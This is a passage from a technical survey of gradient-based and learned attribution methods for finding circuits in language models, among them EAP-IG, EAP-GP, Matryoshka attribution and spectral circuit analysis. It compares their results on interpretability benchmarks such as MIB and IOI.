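The superscript $(k)$ marks a value from the $k$th blend. The sum runs from the counterfactual to the original, so its sign is opposite to that of a patching effect.

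Suppose an input $x$ rises from 0 to 1, a node computes $a = x^2$, and the metric is $a^2$. The slope of the metric with respect to $a$ is $2x^2$, which averages 0.67 along the path. The node's total change is 1, so the shortcut gives $0.67 \times 1 = 0.67$. Conductance gives more weight to the later part of the path, because the node changes faster there, and yields the correct total of 1.

The distinction seems to matter little in practice. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) call the shortcut technically incorrect but find that the two formulas agree strongly on a standard set of circuit tasks.

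Conductance also suggests a way to score positions that, unlike the sum over nodes, counts nothing twice within a layer. In any layer, the residual stream vectors at all positions together determine the output, so by the chain rule their conductances add up to $M(x) - M(x')$. At the embeddings, these scores equal IG's token scores. After the last layer, the final position has all the credit, since only that position feeds into the prediction. In between, the scores should show credit moving from the names towards "to". One IG run provides the activations and gradients for every layer, so a mask could include each position that scores highly in any layer. How useful this is for finding circuits is still an open question.

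### Bending the path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, followed the gradient for one IOI edge along EAP-IG's straight path. It was close to zero in the first and last fifths, so two of every five evenly spaced steps contributed almost nothing. Their method, EAP-GP, chooses the path according to the model's behaviour instead. Starting from the original activation $\gamma_0$, it repeats

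$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j}\lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(a')\rVert^2$$

where $G$ is the model's output and $a'$ the counterfactual activation. Each step moves in the direction that brings the output closer to the counterfactual output most quickly, which should steer the path away from flat regions. The score is the difference between the two activations times the average gradient over the points visited.

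As written, this isn't a true path integral. Every step has length 1, so five steps may not end at the counterfactual. EAP-GP also multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference rather than by the steps actually taken, so completeness isn't guaranteed. The case for EAP-GP therefore depends on its results. This table compares circuits with 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges, or about 810, where 100% means the circuit matches the full model's metric.

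| Method | IOI | Greater-Than | Time on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 s |

The improvement on IOI is large, but on Greater-Than all three methods scored close to the maximum. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to unstable directions near the counterfactual. They compared EAP-GP only with attribution patching and EAP-IG, so we can't tell whether it would beat the average of the gradients at the two endpoints.

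### What better edge scores did for circuits

In the original EAP-IG comparison, Hanna and colleagues built GPT-2 small circuits of up to 2,000 edges for six tasks.

| Task | EAP-IG compared with attribution patching |
|---|---|
| IOI | Both level off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 |
| Gender bias | Both exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | About 0.1 higher in small circuits |
| Country of a capital city | At least 0.2 higher at every size |
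| Subject-verb agreement | Attribution patching fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Category of an object | Large gap that grows with circuit size |

Circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8 on IOI, so much of the error on that task remained after averaging the gradient. On subject-verb agreement, attribution patching failed largely because it scored one edge too low, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP. The other methods ranked this edge highly.

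EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching effects on every task, and attribution patching's scores always had a lower one. But attribution patching ranked the full list of edges more accurately, and EAP-IG was better only among roughly the top 50. A few edges evidently matter so much that ranking them correctly outweighs thousands of small mistakes further down the list.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues later tested such methods on more models and tasks, and EAP-IG performed best on most of them. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) checked the stability of EAP-IG's edge scores by computing them on ten resamples of the training prompts. Some edges had a positive score in some resamples and a negative one in others: 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI, and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice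 questions. The sign indicates whether an edge helps or hurts the right answer, so the method couldn't reliably determine which of the two these edges do.

MIB's two summary measures are the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and the circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the area between that curve and 1. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. Keeping only edges whose score was reliably positive or negative raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task on the validation data. It improved CMD in only two, and for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, CMD worsened from 0.025 to 0.285. This filter can therefore improve a circuit's performance on the task while making its behavior less like the full model's.

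Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the greedy algorithm with an exact optimizer, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. This raised the total scores significantly but barely improved faithfulness, so the scores are more likely than the search to be what limits faithfulness.

### Learning the ranking directly

The best current result on MIB comes from Matryoshka attribution (MAttr), which learns its scores by trial instead of reading them off a gradient formula:

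1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Draw a random circuit size $k$.
3. Turn the scores into weights $w_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$ between 0 and 1, choosing the constant $c_k$ so that the weights add up to $k$.
4. Run the model, replacing each component's output with a blend that is $w_i$ original and $1 - w_i$ counterfactual.
5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to favour the original answer, and return to step 2.

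If three components score 2, 0 and −2, their weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for $k = 2$. Every weight grows with $k$, so a single set of scores defines a nested series of circuits. Training takes 500 steps for heads and MLPs and 5,000 for edges.

When MAttr starts from scores of zero and uses plain gradient descent, its first step approximates, in expectation, a version of IG that gives more weight to the middle of the path and subtracts the average score. Later steps can account for interactions that IG misses, because each gradient comes from a model already partly patched according to the current ranking.

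On MIB's hidden test set, MAttr for edges had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues also tuned and reran the older methods, and MAttr significantly outperformed every one they tested, both for edges and for whole components. MAttr ranked attention heads much as the weaker gradient methods did, and differed from them mainly in how it ranked MLPs.

The size of the lead should be interpreted with care, because a circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A CPR of 5.6 means that many of these circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. They can do this by leaving out parts that work against that answer, which MAttr's training rewarded. CPR also depends mostly on large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the edges make up half of the area, while those with less than 1% of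 the edges, the ones small enough to interpret, make up less than 1%.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose a second measure, compactness, which tracks how often the circuit scores the original answer above the counterfactual one. It uses a logarithmic scale to give small circuits proper weight. On this measure, IG performs close to standard MAttr and slightly better in some settings. Sampling small values of $k$ more often in training puts MAttr ahead again but somewhat worsens its CPR. MAttr is therefore the strongest method overall, but its advantage in small circuits is much narrower than it appears from the leaderboard.

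In some of these experiments, on Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues scored each MLP neuron separately at each token, and MAttr again had the highest CPR. These experiments didn't include relevance patching, which had beaten ten-step IG on the same model's neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, so it is unclear whether MAttr or relevance patching does better there.

MAttr can't simply replace the step of writing a schema. It learns one score per component from many prompts, so a position's score makes sense only if that position plays the same role in all of them. The schema aligns these roles. One could instead train MAttr separately on each of the fifteen prompts that Claude sees, which at 500 steps each would take 7,500 forward and backward passes.

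### Without counterfactual prompts

All of these edge methods need a counterfactual prompt. *Beyond Patching* introduces spectral circuit analysis (SCA), which uses paraphrases instead. For each of 100 examples of a task, SCA averages the gradient with respect to the model's weights, rather than its activations, over five paraphrases. It then looks for directions that the examples share, separately for the attention heads and the MLP in each layer.

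Suppose two examples have gradients (3, 0.2) and (3, −0.2). Their shared direction is the first coordinate, which accounts for 99.6% of the total squared length. SCA keeps enough directions to cover 95% of that total, so it drops the second coordinate as noise. A head or MLP matrix scores highly if it carries a large share of the kept directions and the gradients in its part of the layer point the same way across examples.

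The researchers tested each ranking by patching the top heads with counterfactual values and measuring how fast the behaviour disappeared. They needed counterfactual prompts for this test but not to compute the scores. SCA was about as good as EAP-IG on six GPT-2 small tasks and did better among the top ten heads on four of them. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients was hardly better than a random order, so the method depends on the shared directions.

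On IOI, the top ten heads ranked by SCA and by EAP-IG all belong to the known 26-head circuit. Overlap with a known circuit doesn't prove that a circuit is faithful. Hanna and colleagues found an attribution patching circuit that contained at least 90% of the known IOI nodes but had a faithfulness of zero.

A more basic limitation of SCA is that it cannot determine where in the prompt a head acts. The model uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient for a weight is a sum over all positions. An effect at "and" and an opposite effect at "to" can cancel before the analysis begins. SCA could still help find which heads a circuit needs.

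### One schema for many prompts

The masks and the unstable signs both suggest that a model may handle different prompts for the same task in different ways. In 2026, Franco and colleagues traced circuits one prompt at a time and found no single IOI circuit in GPT-2, Pythia or Gemma 2. Different sentence templates led to systematically different mechanisms, though the prompts fell into families with similar circuits.

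Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different sets of edges can carry out the same computation, so a difference in edges between circuits doesn't prove a difference in mechanism. But when the mechanisms do differ, averaging over a dataset can hide them. PEAP averages signed edge scores across prompts, so an edge that scores 2 on half of them and −2 on the other half averages 0 and drops out of the circuit. PEAP prevents this cancellation between positions but not between prompts.

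The same schema can work for prompts that rely on different mechanisms, because it only determines which positions a circuit can represent separately. If one family of prompts uses the position after the first name and another doesn't, a schema with a separate span for that position works for both, and each family's circuit can include or omit edges at that position. Researchers would need to average the edge scores separately for each family. A mask rule that requires a token to be important in many prompts could discard a position that matters a great deal in one small family. It would be safer to group the prompts first and mark any position that is consistently important within a group.

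Prompts that put the roles in a different order need a second schema if each role is to keep its own span, as with the two name orders in IOI.

### From edges back to tokens

Averaged gradients find better edges, but they may not choose better tokens. EAP-IG and token-level IG can use the same path and the same gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the gradients by the change in a node's output, which can be large at the final "to", whereas token-level IG with the same counterfactual multiplies them by the change in the embedding, which is zero there. The success of EAP-IG is therefore better evidence for scoring positions by their internal activity than for replacing input × gradient with IG at the input.

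The circuit benchmarks also don't test the choice of positions. MIB's standard edges apply to the whole prompt, so when EAP-IG correctly ranks the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, the ranking shows that the words matter to this MLP but not which ones.

Errors also have different consequences in the two methods. One badly placed edge in an edge ranking can ruin a circuit, whereas a token score only has to put about fifteen tokens on the right side of a threshold, after which Claude may correct a mistake or introduce a new one. A direct test would keep PEAP's edge scores fixed, change only the token score, and compare schemas with equal numbers of spans, because finer spans can make a circuit smaller even when the token score is no better.
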